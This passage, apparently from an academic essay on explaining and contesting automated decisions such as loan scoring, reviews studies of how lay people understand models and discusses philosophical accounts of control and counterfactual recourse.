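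Another of their examples supports their view better. A man with late-stage cancer comes from a culture in which food matters greatly, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy eating. His physician leans towards chemotherapy, which might give him a few more years but would leave him with mouth ulcers and no appetite. A program recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity. If he learns only that his ethnicity was a factor, he may reject advice that is right for him. If he reads that chemotherapy would take away the pleasure of eating, he can see why the advice fits.

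This is a good argument for giving patients justifications. But the patient may have a cousin of the same ethnicity who has never cared about food, and learning about the proxy would warn the cousin that the program may be wrong about him. A justification could also warn him if it said that he valued food, because he would know that was false, but not if it mentioned only things that were true of both men.

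Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that a program's actual rule may be no use for planning, because it may be impossible for an applicant to meet. If a biased program marks down a Black applicant for his race, he can't change his race, but he can try to keep a good credit record and a decent job. They say he needs to satisfy the banker who reads the justification. This works only if a banker really does decide, and they restrict their argument to systems where a person accepts or rejects each recommendation. If a lender's program decides alone, an applicant who meets every reasonable standard and scores 95 still doesn't get the loan.

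They hold that people should be able to contest a decision only for failing to meet the proper standards, so how a program reached it is irrelevant. This is plausible for the cancer patient, whose own priorities largely determine what is right for him. A borrower's case is different, because part of her complaint may be that the lender applied one standard to her and another to somebody else.

### Bogus justifications

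A program that always produces an argument will produce one for its mistakes too. Muralidharan and Savulescu offer several replies to this objection. They say that people's difficulty in spotting a bad argument doesn't make a good one weaker. For example, an argument from a program that is right 80 per cent of the time might reveal a decisive fact that a program with a 99 per cent record had missed. They add that a justifiable program can also be made reliable, which leaves fewer mistakes to defend. They also argue that people are better at finding errors in other people's reasoning than at constructing sound reasoning themselves, which is why scientists have peer review.

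The point about force is correct, but it doesn't support their conclusion that laws such as the EU's AI Act should require justifiability instead of transparency. Whether that would be wise depends on how well real readers can tell good arguments from bad ones.

A program's reliability helps less than it seems to. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are correct, and a loan officer reads a justification for each. She spots half of the unsound justifications and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the sound ones, so she corrects 50 mistakes and introduces 45. If the program improves to 960 correct recommendations and she reads no better, she corrects 20 mistakes and introduces 48, so the lender would do better to ignore her rejections.

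A loan applicant might be able to spot a bad justification. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that any defence of a wrong decision must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, and they cite evidence that language models invent more when asked to defend a falsehood. However, the reader they describe is an expert in the subject. The applicant can check what a justification says about her own debts, but she is poorly placed to judge a claim about which borrowers default.

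The most serious difficulty comes from another of their examples, in which a bank's program refuses a Black applicant with a credit score of 680. The justification given is that he needed 720, but the program refuses similar white applicants only if they score below about 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. The justification he receives can therefore be free of false facts and bad inferences, and even a careful reader could not find the bias in it.

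Muralidharan and Savulescu agree that this bank is unfair. They propose auditing the justifications for consistency across applicants. They doubt that looking inside the program would make the bias easier to find, since even a fair program may use race or a proxy for it when past injustice has affected people's ability to repay. That is a reason not to condemn a program merely because it uses race. But if a simple program set one threshold for Black applicants and a lower one for white applicants, anyone who looked inside could quickly see the problem. Auditing may well be the better method for a large neural network, but an applicant can't do it alone, because it requires many people's justifications and he has only his own.

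It also matters who writes the justification. Babic and colleagues, including Savulescu, describe justification as moral reasoning that is not automated, though they leave open whether it ever should be. If a bank employee has to write the reasons and answer for them, she may notice that she gave different ones last week. A program that writes a new argument for each case has no record of its earlier arguments unless someone builds one in.

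### What a decision subject needs to understand

Sokol and Flach object that people may learn from a justification why a decision is correct without learning anything they can apply to other situations. This is a drawback only for some purposes.

| What she wants to do | What she has to grasp | What she can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a false record | Which recorded facts counted against her | The weights |
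| Plan a new application | What the lender would decide if she made particular changes | Good reasons for the rule |
| Object to the rule | Why a feature should or shouldn't count | Her exact score |
| Object to unequal treatment | How the lender decides about similar people | The calculation inside the model |
| Decide whether to follow a recommendation | How it fits her own aims | The calculation inside the model |

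Correcting a record takes the least understanding, and she may need only a list of the facts used. Planning takes the kind of understanding Ben has, though only for the changes she might realistically make. The account can be simplified as long as it holds for those changes, but it has to describe the rule the lender actually uses. If the program takes points off for moving house, she needs to know this before she moves, even if nobody at the lender could defend the deduction.

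To object to the rule itself, she needs an understanding closer to Carla's. She still needs to know the actual rule, because she can't object to a feature if she doesn't know that the lender uses it. If she suspects that the lender treats her worse than others like her, she needs to know what happened to other applicants, or to find someone who does, because neither her score nor a well-argued letter will settle whether she is right.

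## Experiments on what laypeople understand

Many experiments test whether people understand automated decisions by asking them to predict a model's output in a new case. Researchers first show people the model or an explanation, then compare their predictions with the actual output. A lender could test an applicant's understanding the same way, by asking her what it would decide about her neighbour. Some researchers also check whether people notice when the model is wrong, which requires knowledge of the world as well as of the model.

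### Apartment prices in New York

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) reported four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants. They recruited the participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They registered their hypotheses before each experiment so that they couldn't choose them later to fit the results.

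Participants estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for, most of them with a model's help. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, and one group got no model. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to a model with two features or one with eight, and either showed them the weights or hid them. Everybody saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. The four groups with a model also saw the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment, so differences between those groups came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

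The two-feature model, in dollars, was

predicted price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000.

After practising on ten apartments, participants saw twelve new ones. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The guess measured how well participants could simulate the model, and the estimate measured how closely they followed it.

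Ten of the apartments were ordinary. The other two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which neither model took into account. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula gives $1,190,000. The researchers invented the other, a one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with three bathrooms. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000 for it, compared with $816,000 if it had one bathroom. Few buyers would pay $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom home, so participants should have estimated a price well below the model's.

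The table gives each difference in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics. A standard deviation measures how much people's results vary. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.8 large.

| Experiment | Participants | Simulating the model: two visible weights against the other displays | Following it on ordinary apartments: two visible weights against eight hidden ones | Correcting it on the three-bathroom apartment: visible against hidden weights |
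|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Better by 0.9 | No reliable difference | Worse by 0.2 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | Better by 1.0 | No reliable difference | Worse by 0.3 |
| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | Not measured | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| 4. Warning about unusual apartments | 800 | Not measured | Not reported | Worse by 0.4 without the warning, no reliable difference with it |

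People who saw the two weights were clearly the best at predicting the model's output, but they didn't use the model any better. They followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following it would have helped them. On ordinary apartments, participants' own estimates were on average further from the true price than the model's predictions were. (A small benefit could have escaped notice, because the researchers chose the size of the first experiment to detect a difference of at least $50,000.)

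In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at simulating the model, strayed furthest from its predictions and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the result was the same both times.

Seeing the model's weights also made people less likely to correct its price for the three-bathroom apartment. The effect was small in the first experiment. Going by the published figures, people who saw the weights stayed about $37,000 closer to the model's price of roughly $1.5 million. In the second experiment, the researchers scaled prices down to typical American levels in case participants had been unfamiliar with New York prices. The effect was then somewhat larger.

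The effect didn't appear in the third experiment, where participants priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model and then revised their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that pricing an apartment first made people look at it more carefully and notice the unusual number of bathrooms. The number on the screen may also have influenced their estimates. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who could see the weights guessed it well, so they were looking at a number close to the model's, which was much too high. In the third, everyone was looking at their own earlier estimate.

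In the fourth experiment, the researchers dropped the guessing step, used only the two-feature model and showed some participants a red message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's weights again stayed closer to its inflated price than people who didn't. The message led people to correct the model more and removed most of the harm from seeing the weights. No difference between the two groups remained for the 726-square-foot apartment. For an even odder apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

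Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights overloaded people with information, so that they overlooked the apartment itself. But two weights and a constant aren't much information. Alternatively, the formula may have made the high price look justified. Seeing that each bathroom adds $350,000 gives people an apparent reason for a price of $1.5 million, which they might otherwise question. The red message would help in either case, so the fourth experiment can't show which explanation is right.

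The weights did help the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the formula and seeing how much it would overvalue an extra bathroom. People can evidently use visible weights to find a model's mistakes if they are looking for mistakes and know how to read a formula. The participants, by contrast, looked at one apartment at a time for a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50.

The participants were also closer to loan officers than to loan applicants, because they used a model to judge something other than themselves and had nothing at stake in its output. The results on simulation matter most for applicants, who need to predict a lender's decision to plan. These results support showing people the model's weights, provided there are very few of them.

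### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) suggests why explanations might help people predict a model but not catch its errors. The paper reviewed 32 earlier papers and found that researchers had tested whether people could give the right answer to a problem, say what the model would answer, or tell when the model was wrong. Developers usually derive an explanation from the model alone, so it can teach people what the model will do, but it can't show them that the model is wrong unless they already know something about the subject.

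Suppose a lender tells an applicant that the code R7 in her credit file lowered her score by 40 points. She can predict that the lender will deduct 40 points from anyone else with that code. But she can't say whether it should, because she doesn't know what R7 means. If she learns that it marks a repaid loan, she can see that something is wrong.

Chen and colleagues derive this result formally and support it with experiments on people. Participants agreed with the model more often when the researchers took away their intuitions about the task. They also agreed more readily when an explanation matched their intuitions. The researchers acknowledge that these experiments don't test the formal result directly. The second finding is somewhat worrying because people's intuitions may be wrong, and an explanation that appeals to a common prejudice could make a bad decision more persuasive.

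Knowing the subject isn't enough, though. Participants in the apartment experiments knew something useful about bathrooms, since those without a model made better estimates for the real two-bathroom apartment than those with one. Participants who saw the model's weights presumably knew just as much, but in three of the four experiments they used that knowledge less on the three-bathroom apartment.

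### Letting people experiment

Some explanations have clearly improved people's scores. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people online to work out how a program decided on applications to a graduate school. The program added up weighted features, as the price model did, and sorted applicants into four classes from strong reject to strong accept. The researchers generated 100 fictional applicants from a public university's statistics, judged the applicants themselves, and trained the program on those judgements.

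Participants used one of four displays. Two showed the model's workings as a coloured bar, with each part representing the contribution of one of the applicant's fifteen attributes. The other two showed only the attributes and the decision. One display of each kind let participants change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision change, while the other only let them browse fixed examples.

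A quiz then tested whether participants could predict the program's decisions and say which changes would alter them. It included unnamed attributes so that participants couldn't rely on what they already believed about admissions. Showing the workings and allowing changes each improved scores. Allowing changes was more effective but took participants longer. Neither affected how much participants trusted the program.

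Fifteen visible contributions helped people, although eight visible weights had made people worse at simulating the price model. One likely reason is that the bar showed the result of the arithmetic, while people who read the price formula had to multiply and add for themselves. Choosing among four classes is also easier than guessing a price. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether people could recognise a bad admissions decision, so their results don't conflict with the finding that seeing a model's weights can make its mistakes harder to notice.

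Later studies found mixed results on whether letting people experiment helps them understand. Bove and colleagues tried an interactive display about insurance in 2022 and found that people liked it better but didn't understand more. In 2023 they found that people in a loan scenario understood more when they could explore several counterfactual explanations instead of one. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reviews these results and points out a common flaw in such comparisons. People who can interact with a display often see more information than people who can't, so any improvement may come from the extra information.

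Their own experiment, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, was meant to separate the two. They gave 64 students half an hour to investigate a model with anonymous features. Features A, B and C affected its yes-or-no output, while D and E had no effect. Students could pick any of ten cases and ask the program for counterfactual explanations, which it supplied ten at a time, as often as they liked. The groups differed in who controlled the search for these explanations. One group had fixed settings. For another, the program changed the settings at random. Students in the last group had sliders that let them make the program more or less likely to change a feature, or exclude it altogether.

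| | Fixed settings | Random settings | Student's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| "I understand how the algorithm works", from 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they learned no more and found the work more demanding and frustrating. They often used the sliders to exclude features, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to simplify the task.

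With only about 21 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Scores were high in every group, which left little room for improvement. Every group received explanations, so the results can't show how much the explanations taught anyone. The students were probably better prepared than most applicants would be. All were taking technical or engineering subjects, almost half were studying computer science, and the researchers excluded six people who failed a check on the instructions.

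The experiment also does not refute what Cheng and colleagues found, because participants in the two studies controlled different things. Cheng's participants changed an applicant's attributes and saw what the model decided, as a loan applicant does when she types a lower debt into an online form. The Karlsruhe students adjusted how a program searched for explanations. An applicant using those sliders would have to learn how the search worked as well as how the lender decided, though only the lender's rule matters to her.

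Even professionals from other fields may find such explanations hard to follow. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several standard explanations of an automated credit decision, and analysed nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and thought they left out information. The group was very small, and lawyers may look for things that borrowers don't need. But most borrowers would probably not find the same explanations easier.

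### The Austrian employment algorithm

A quiz about fictional students reveals little about how people reason when a system could affect their own lives, but interviews can reveal more. For *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people about a program that Austria's public employment agency, the AMS, had planned to use on job-seekers. The agency tested it briefly in 2018 and later suspended it because of legal objections.

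The program estimated a person's chances of finding work from facts such as age, gender, citizenship and education. It compared everyone with a standard group of young men with secondary schooling. It counted caring responsibilities only for women. The agency would give less support to people with high chances and regular support to those with medium chances, and would refer those with low chances elsewhere. An employee would confirm or correct each result.

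The researchers recruited people in two cafés, a car repair garage and an employment office, mainly looking for people who weren't experts on algorithms. Everyone saw a flowchart that followed a fictional job-seeker called Hannah through the whole process. Ten people read additional text, ten heard a researcher explain the chart and could interrupt with questions, and ten clicked through an interactive version. Everyone then had to explain how the program would treat a new person, and why it had ranked a man without care duties above a similar woman with care duties.

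The researchers analysed the answers with a framework from education research in which someone who understands a subject can explain it, interpret it, apply it, view it critically, empathise with other people's views and reflect on their own. Nobody did all six, but several people combined up to four in one answer. For example, one participant thought an experienced older man's score was too low because restaurants and hotels were short of staff and employers would overlook his age. The participant was using knowledge about jobs that the program didn't take into account, much as people in the apartment experiments could use their knowledge about bathrooms.

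Everyone could say something about whether the program was fair, but the quality of the answers varied a lot. One 51-year-old job-seeker discussed a 49-year-old man with a low score. People over 50 would get extra support whatever their score, and the job-seeker thought the man should be counted among them. He understood the age cutoff and objected to it. A car mechanic who had struggled with the text called a decision fair because it matched his own opinion. He had also forgotten how the calculation worked, as people with less education did more often.

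The people who read text had more trouble than the others, and those who talked with the researcher showed more empathy and reflected more on their own views. With ten people in each group, these differences may partly reflect who was in each one, so they don't establish that an agency should explain its decisions in conversation. The conversation group included most of the job-seekers and three of the five people who worked in employment services, while none of the readers was looking for work. Schmude and colleagues report that job-seekers tended to respond with empathy anyway.

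These interviews show that people without technical training can discuss a fairly complicated system intelligently after a short explanation. They don't show how much the explanation helped, because the researchers didn't interview a similar group without it. The participants could also ask someone questions, which a refused applicant reading a letter at home usually can't do.

### Feeling that one understands

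In the Karlsruhe experiment, the students with fixed settings rated their own understanding highest, although they did about as well on the test as the students with sliders. Kölmel and colleagues see this as a sign of the illusion of explanatory depth, the overconfidence that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. But the students with sliders may instead have underestimated themselves because they had found the task so tiring. Since the two groups did about equally well, their ratings don't show which group was mistaken.

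Asking people about their understanding before and after a test gives better evidence. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers, none of them technical experts. Participants used feature weights for single predictions, produced by a method called SHAP, to try to work out how the model behaved in general. After the researchers tested their understanding, participants thought they understood less than they had before.

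People can also learn more than they realise. In the experiment on university admissions, showing people the model's workings improved their quiz scores but not their ratings of how well they understood it. A university that relied on a satisfaction survey might drop the coloured bar even though the bar had taught people something. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw two weights were slightly more confident that the model was right than people who saw a black box with eight features, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence was not reliable when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

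In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let laypeople decide what they wanted to know. They interviewed 24 people from a job agency and an apartment complex with mostly retired residents. Participants had to decide whether an organisation should adopt an employment prediction program or a wristband that monitors the health of elderly people. They could question a researcher in two 15-minute periods, and were given a list of suggested questions in the second.

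Participants became more confident as they received answers, but they struggled to judge how much they had understood. Some also had trouble finding the information they needed, or tried to rely on somebody else to understand the system for them. Relying on somebody else can be sensible, but a job-seeker who does so needs an adviser who knows the system and acts in her interest.

People who thought the system posed little risk mostly asked how it worked, while those who thought it posed a high risk asked why an organisation wanted to use it at all. Neither a list of weights nor a counterfactual explanation would answer that second question.

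## What counts as control over a decision

People who ask why an organisation wants to use a system at all may also want a say in whether it does. If so, they are asking for control, which is harder to grant than information because the organisation has to give something up.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write at length about losing control of AI seldom define control. The paper defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and wouldn't come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, humanity doesn't control the sunrise, because the sun would rise whatever people did. Nobody controls a fair lottery either, because a winner can't repeat the success at will. A loan applicant with a score of 150 gets her loan without doing anything, so her approval doesn't show that she had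 any control over the lender's decision.

This definition is about getting what one wants, and it doesn't require power over any particular thing or person. An applicant who is refused a loan may decide to rent a flat instead of buying one. If she can reliably find a home she likes, she is in control of where she lives, though not of what the lender does. Chin and colleagues count the ability to replace a failed goal as part of control, but giving up at the first failure as a way of losing it. They recommend always saying who is in control and at what level. The question here is narrower than theirs. It is whether the decision subject can control what the decision maker does about her. Without that restriction, anyone who lowered her hopes far enough would count as controlling the decision.

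### What control takes

Chin and colleagues argue that reaching a goal requires repeatedly sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat that keeps an office between 18 and 22 degrees measures the temperature, compares it with that range and switches the heating on or off as needed. The heating must also be powerful enough, because a weak boiler will leave the office cold in a blizzard however well the thermostat works. They also draw on 1970s cybernetics for the point that good decisions require a good model of whatever one is trying to influence.

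The refused applicant from the loan example needs the same things. She learns her score from the letter and, using the formula as her model, works out that she should pay off her debt. To do that she also needs 10,000 euros, which understanding the formula doesn't give her.

This lends some support to Liu and Xu's claim that control requires understanding. However, Chin and colleagues distinguish the person who sets a goal from the system she uses to reach it, and only the system has to contain the model. An office worker can set a thermostat to 20 degrees without knowing how it works, and the applicant can leave the formula to a debt adviser.

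### Influence, prediction, consent and authority

Almost everything the applicant does with her money influences her score. If she moves house she loses 20 points, whether or not she knows it. Influence becomes control only if she can use it to get the result she wants. The political philosopher Philip Pettit includes this condition in his account of how citizens control a state, in *On the People's Terms*. Their influence has to push the government in a direction they find acceptable, and it has to be "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious". For automated decisions, "unconditioned" matters most. It means, roughly, that the influence mustn't depend on someone else's willingness to go along with it. If a branch manager sometimes overturns a refusal when a customer pleads with him, his customers have influence, but they may lose it when he retires.

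Predicting a model's decisions is also different from controlling them. In the experiments on New York apartments, people who saw a model's two weights could predict its prices well, but they couldn't change them.

A person can consent to a decision without gaining control over it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, describes consent as making an act permissible that would otherwise be wrong. In one of his examples, a car owner lets someone use the car while the owner is out of the country. The borrower may take the car, but the owner doesn't choose the route. A loan applicant who ticks a box agreeing to automated scoring likewise permits the lender to score her without gaining any say in the score. Lazar adds that people can withdraw consent. This gives her some control, provided the lender must then stop scoring her but still consider her application.

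Formal authority is the right to give orders or make decisions, and military writers often use "control" in this sense. Someone can have formal authority and still achieve little. Chin and colleagues mention a heating system that could warm a room but that someone has set never to run at full power. Similarly, a complaints officer might have the authority to reverse any refusal, but her manager lets her reverse only two a month. People can also have great influence without formal authority. Lazar's example is the head of Northpointe, the company behind the COMPAS risk scores, who has no authority over judges but could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the company's engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness.

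### Four things a person might control

An applicant who says that she wants control over a lender's decision could mean several things.

| What she wants to control | Example | What she depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Her own inputs | Paying off her debt | Her finances, and a rule that stays the same |
| One outcome | Getting a refusal reversed | Someone who can reverse it |
| Use of the system on her | Having an employee decide instead | A lender that has to offer this |
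| The rule | Making the lender stop counting years at an address | The lender's managers, or a legislature that can overrule them |

Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. If she gets a refusal reversed, the rule stays the same, and the lender may refuse her next application. An employee who decides instead of the program may also refuse her. Even control over the rule can leave her worse off. If she persuades the lender to stop counting years at an address but it keeps the threshold at 100, her score falls from 70 to 50.

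Control over inputs is the least secure, because it works only while the rule stays the same. Suppose she spends a year paying off her debt. By then she has lived at her address for 3 years, so her score is 80 + 30 = 110. But if the lender has meanwhile raised the threshold to 120, it refuses her again, although she did everything the old rule required.

### One-way power

Lazar defines power as one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same in return. The lender has this power over the applicant. Its refusal may stop her from buying a flat, leave her with only expensive loans, and lead her to believe that she is bad with money. Losing one customer will hardly affect the lender.

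Lazar thinks such power is sometimes acceptable, since it can protect weak people from strong ones. But he thinks good results are not enough to justify it. Those who have power must also have the right to hold it and must stay within limits. When they govern others and the stakes are high, they should follow rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and answer to people who can challenge their decisions and ultimately replace them.

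His *Lecture I* (2024) says that if A has power over B but has to follow proper procedures, then B also has power over A, because B can force A to comply. The applicant still couldn't make the lender approve her, but she could make it show her the evidence and listen to her answer. She has this power only if she can actually force the lender to comply, so a promise to treat like cases alike gives her none if no court or regulator will hold the lender to it.

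On Pettit's theory, a person is unfree in a choice if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in it, even if that power is never used. Someone with a kind master who never gives orders is still unfree, because the master could start at any time. Pettit calls this condition domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes domination more generally as an unjust, unconstrained imbalance of power that lets agents or systems control other agents or the conditions in which they act.

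Suppose that for ten years, purely out of goodwill, a lender has corrected every mistaken refusal that customers pointed out. The customers seem to have control over mistaken refusals by Chin and colleagues' definition, because they reliably get them corrected, but they don't by Pettit's, because the lender could stop whenever it liked. Lazar sides with neither, and thinks that removing the possibility of interference entirely is both impossible and undesirable. He measures liberty by the risk of wrongful interference, which has been low for these customers.

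The difference matters if the lender starts losing money and closes its complaints desk, because ten good years are weak evidence of how it will behave then. Pettit's test, whether the lender has to respond when it would rather not, is therefore the better test of control. It also allows for degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says domination does. A customer who could win in court within a week has more control than one who could win after two years, who in turn has more than one who relies on goodwill.

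Pettit's theory fits some automated decisions better than others. A tax office clearly interferes with someone when it audits her, but it is less clear that a lender interferes with an applicant when it refuses her a loan, since it is keeping its own money. Lazar's definition covers both cases, because a refusal affects the applicant's prospects whether or not it counts as interference.

Citizens can also control a rule together, for example by electing a legislature that bans it. Pettit relies on popular control to keep governments from dominating people, while *The Limits of Popular Control over Government* argues that popular control can't do this. The applicant has a similar problem with lending. She may be one of a million voters, most of whom have lived at the same address for years and like a rule that rewards them for it. In that case, she doesn't control the rule even though the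 public does.

### Taking away the means

Understanding someone else's decision depends on what a person knows. Controlling it requires a means to which the decision maker must respond, such as a right to a review or money that changes the decision maker's score. If somebody takes that means away, the person loses control but still understands the decision. She can also gain such a means without learning anything about how the decision maker decides, so she can have either understanding or control alone.

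An invented case can vary understanding and control separately. Suppose the law obliges lenders to approve anyone who pledges a car worth at least as much as the loan, whatever their score. Four applicants each have 70 points and have heard of the law. They differ only in whether they know the scoring formula and whether they own a suitable car.

| | Owns a suitable car | Owns no car |
|---|---|---|
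| Knows the formula | Gets the loan, and can say why her score alone would have failed | Doesn't get the loan, and can say exactly why |
| Doesn't know the formula | Gets the loan, and can't say why her score alone would have failed | Doesn't get the loan, and can't say why |

Owning a car determines who gets the loan, and knowing the formula makes no difference. If the applicant who knows the formula has her car stolen, she still understands the lender's scoring but can no longer get the loan. If the lender explains the formula to the applicant who has no car and doesn't know the formula, she learns why the lender refused her but still can't get the loan.

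The example is somewhat artificial. Even the car owner who knows nothing about the formula has to know that pledging her car will work, so control requires some knowledge of the means. The applicant who knows the formula but has no car could eventually gain some control by saving up and paying off her debt. Pledging the car also makes the score irrelevant, so knowing the formula couldn't help. That knowledge matters much more when changing the score is the only way to get the loan.

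### Is understanding already a kind of control?

Some accounts of understanding seem to rule out separating it from control. Woodward's what-if questions are about changes, and Sullivan quotes Hills as writing that people who grasp how a fact is related to the reason for it have that relationship under their control and can manipulate it. *Manipulation is key* (Elber-Dorozko, 2018) describes a popular view of the cognitive sciences on which an important feature of explanations is that they let people manipulate and control the things explained.

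*Explanation, understanding, and control* (Smith, 2014) ties understanding more closely to action. On this account, people understand why something happens only if they have a successful explanation in mind and can use it to form rational intentions in a range of conceivable conditions. If so, it might seem contradictory to say that an applicant fully understands a refusal but has no control over it.

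But according to Hills, people control a relationship between propositions. Someone who can calculate with the lender's weights can work out what the score would be with no debt, while the real debt stays at 10,000 euros. She can know which change would matter without being able to make it. Similarly, people who understand the tides can say how the tides would differ if the moon were farther away, but nobody can move the moon. Smith's account also allows for this, because the conditions only have to be conceivable. An applicant with no savings can rationally intend to pay off her debt if she ever inherits money, but this intention won't get her the loan.

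Sullivan's opening example shows the same gap. A man's house burns down because old batteries sparked in a box, and the fire marshal explains how it happened. He understands the fire and sees how he could have prevented it, but he can't undo it. He can tape his next batteries without anyone's permission, whereas a refused loan applicant may need the lender's cooperation the next time too.

A defender of the objection could reply that people keep an ability even when they have no opportunity to use it. Sullivan explains the philosopher Ernest Sosa's view that a competence involves skill, shape and situation. A potter keeps her skill while asleep, although she is in no shape to use it, and presumably also keeps it when she has no wheel. Similarly, the applicant without savings might have the ability to control the decision and lack only the right situation.

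This is a reasonable way to describe her, but it implies that she needs something besides understanding. Even if understanding is a skill at controlling things, skill is only one part of control. The potter also needs a wheel to make vases, which she can buy from many suppliers. The applicant may need something that only the lender can provide, such as a second look at her case.

But understanding can be the decisive part of control. Suppose two applicants each have 70 points and 10,000 euros in savings. One knows the formula, pays off her debt and reaches 100 points. The other doesn't know it, spends her savings on moving to a better flat and falls to 50.

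### Planning, avoiding and leaving

Understanding can also help people without any response from the decision maker. An applicant who knows the formula can see that she will reach 100 points in three years if nothing else changes. She can postpone buying a flat, avoid a pointless application or go to a lender that doesn't count years at an address. This is control by Chin and colleagues' definition, because she sets attainable goals and reaches them. Critics who dismiss explanations because they don't change the decision overlook this benefit.

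Its value depends on her alternatives. Nobody can choose a different tax office, and if several lenders buy the same scoring software, each will score her with the same formula. Lazar points out that software concentrates power as more people rely on it.

Planning around a rule can also put a person more firmly under someone else's control. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that promises its drivers a bonus for reaching a target, so that they choose to do what the company wants without being directed at every moment. The bonus presumably works better if the drivers understand it, and they may be glad of the money. Similarly, an applicant who stays in a damp flat for three years to earn 30 points may be glad of her loan, but she has let the lender's rule determine where she lives.

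Control over the rule itself does seem to require some understanding, but it needn't be the applicant's. Lazar argues that people can't hold the powerful to limits unless they can tell whether the powerful are keeping to them, so those who govern with such systems have to be able to explain their decisions. He thinks they owe this mainly to the political community, and less to the person a decision is about. They needn't explain every decision as long as they could if asked, and the explanation has to be clear enough for a reasonably competent citizen. A regulator or campaigner who understands the formula could then object to it on the applicant's behalf, but the applicant would depend on their willingness to do so.

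## Changing one's situation to get a different decision

An applicant who can't make a lender change its rule can still seek recourse by changing the facts the rule uses. Computer scientists treat recourse as a search problem. Their methods can suggest a change for a particular applicant to make, and some can also prove that no change she could make would get her a different decision.

### Finding the nearest change that works

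The search has five steps:

1. Write down the person's features as x. For the applicant in the loan example, x is an income of 40, a debt of 10 (both in thousands of euros) and 2 years at her address.
2. List the changes that she can make.
3. Work out where each change would take her. Every such point x′ is reachable.
4. Run the model f on each reachable x′.
5. If f approves any of them, recommend the one nearest to x. If f approves none, she has no recourse.

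"Nearest" needs a definition, because euros and years have no common unit. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggested dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how far people's values typically lie from the middle value:

distance = change in income ÷ MAD of income + change in debt ÷ MAD of debt + change in years ÷ MAD of years

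Suppose these deviations are 12,000 euros, 5,000 euros and 2 years among the lender's customers. Earning 15,000 euros more then has a distance of 15,000 ÷ 12,000 = 1.25, paying off 10,000 euros has a distance of 2, and waiting three years has a distance of 1.5. A computer would recommend the pay rise, which has the smallest distance. If the customers' debts varied twice as much, paying off the debt would have a distance of 1 and the computer would recommend that instead, although it would be no easier for the applicant.

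No computer can try every possible x′ on a large neural network. Wachter and colleagues instead start from some x′ and adjust it little by little to make this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + distance between x and x′

The first part grows as the model's output gets further from the target, and the second grows as x′ gets further from the person's real situation. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Training a network works in much the same way, but it adjusts the weights and keeps the data fixed. Starting the search from different random points can produce different counterfactuals.

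One test used a small network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. A crude measure of distance gave absurd results, such as earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With a better measure, and with race restricted to the two values in the data, the results were readable. One Black student would have had an average predicted grade if she had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. This was good evidence that the prediction depended on race, but she could not use it as advice.

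Wachter and colleagues proposed giving counterfactual explanations to anyone who asks, whether the decision was favourable or not. The explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without requiring the decision maker to reveal the model's internals. They recommended offering several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may depend on something the person can't change.

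### Why recourse matters

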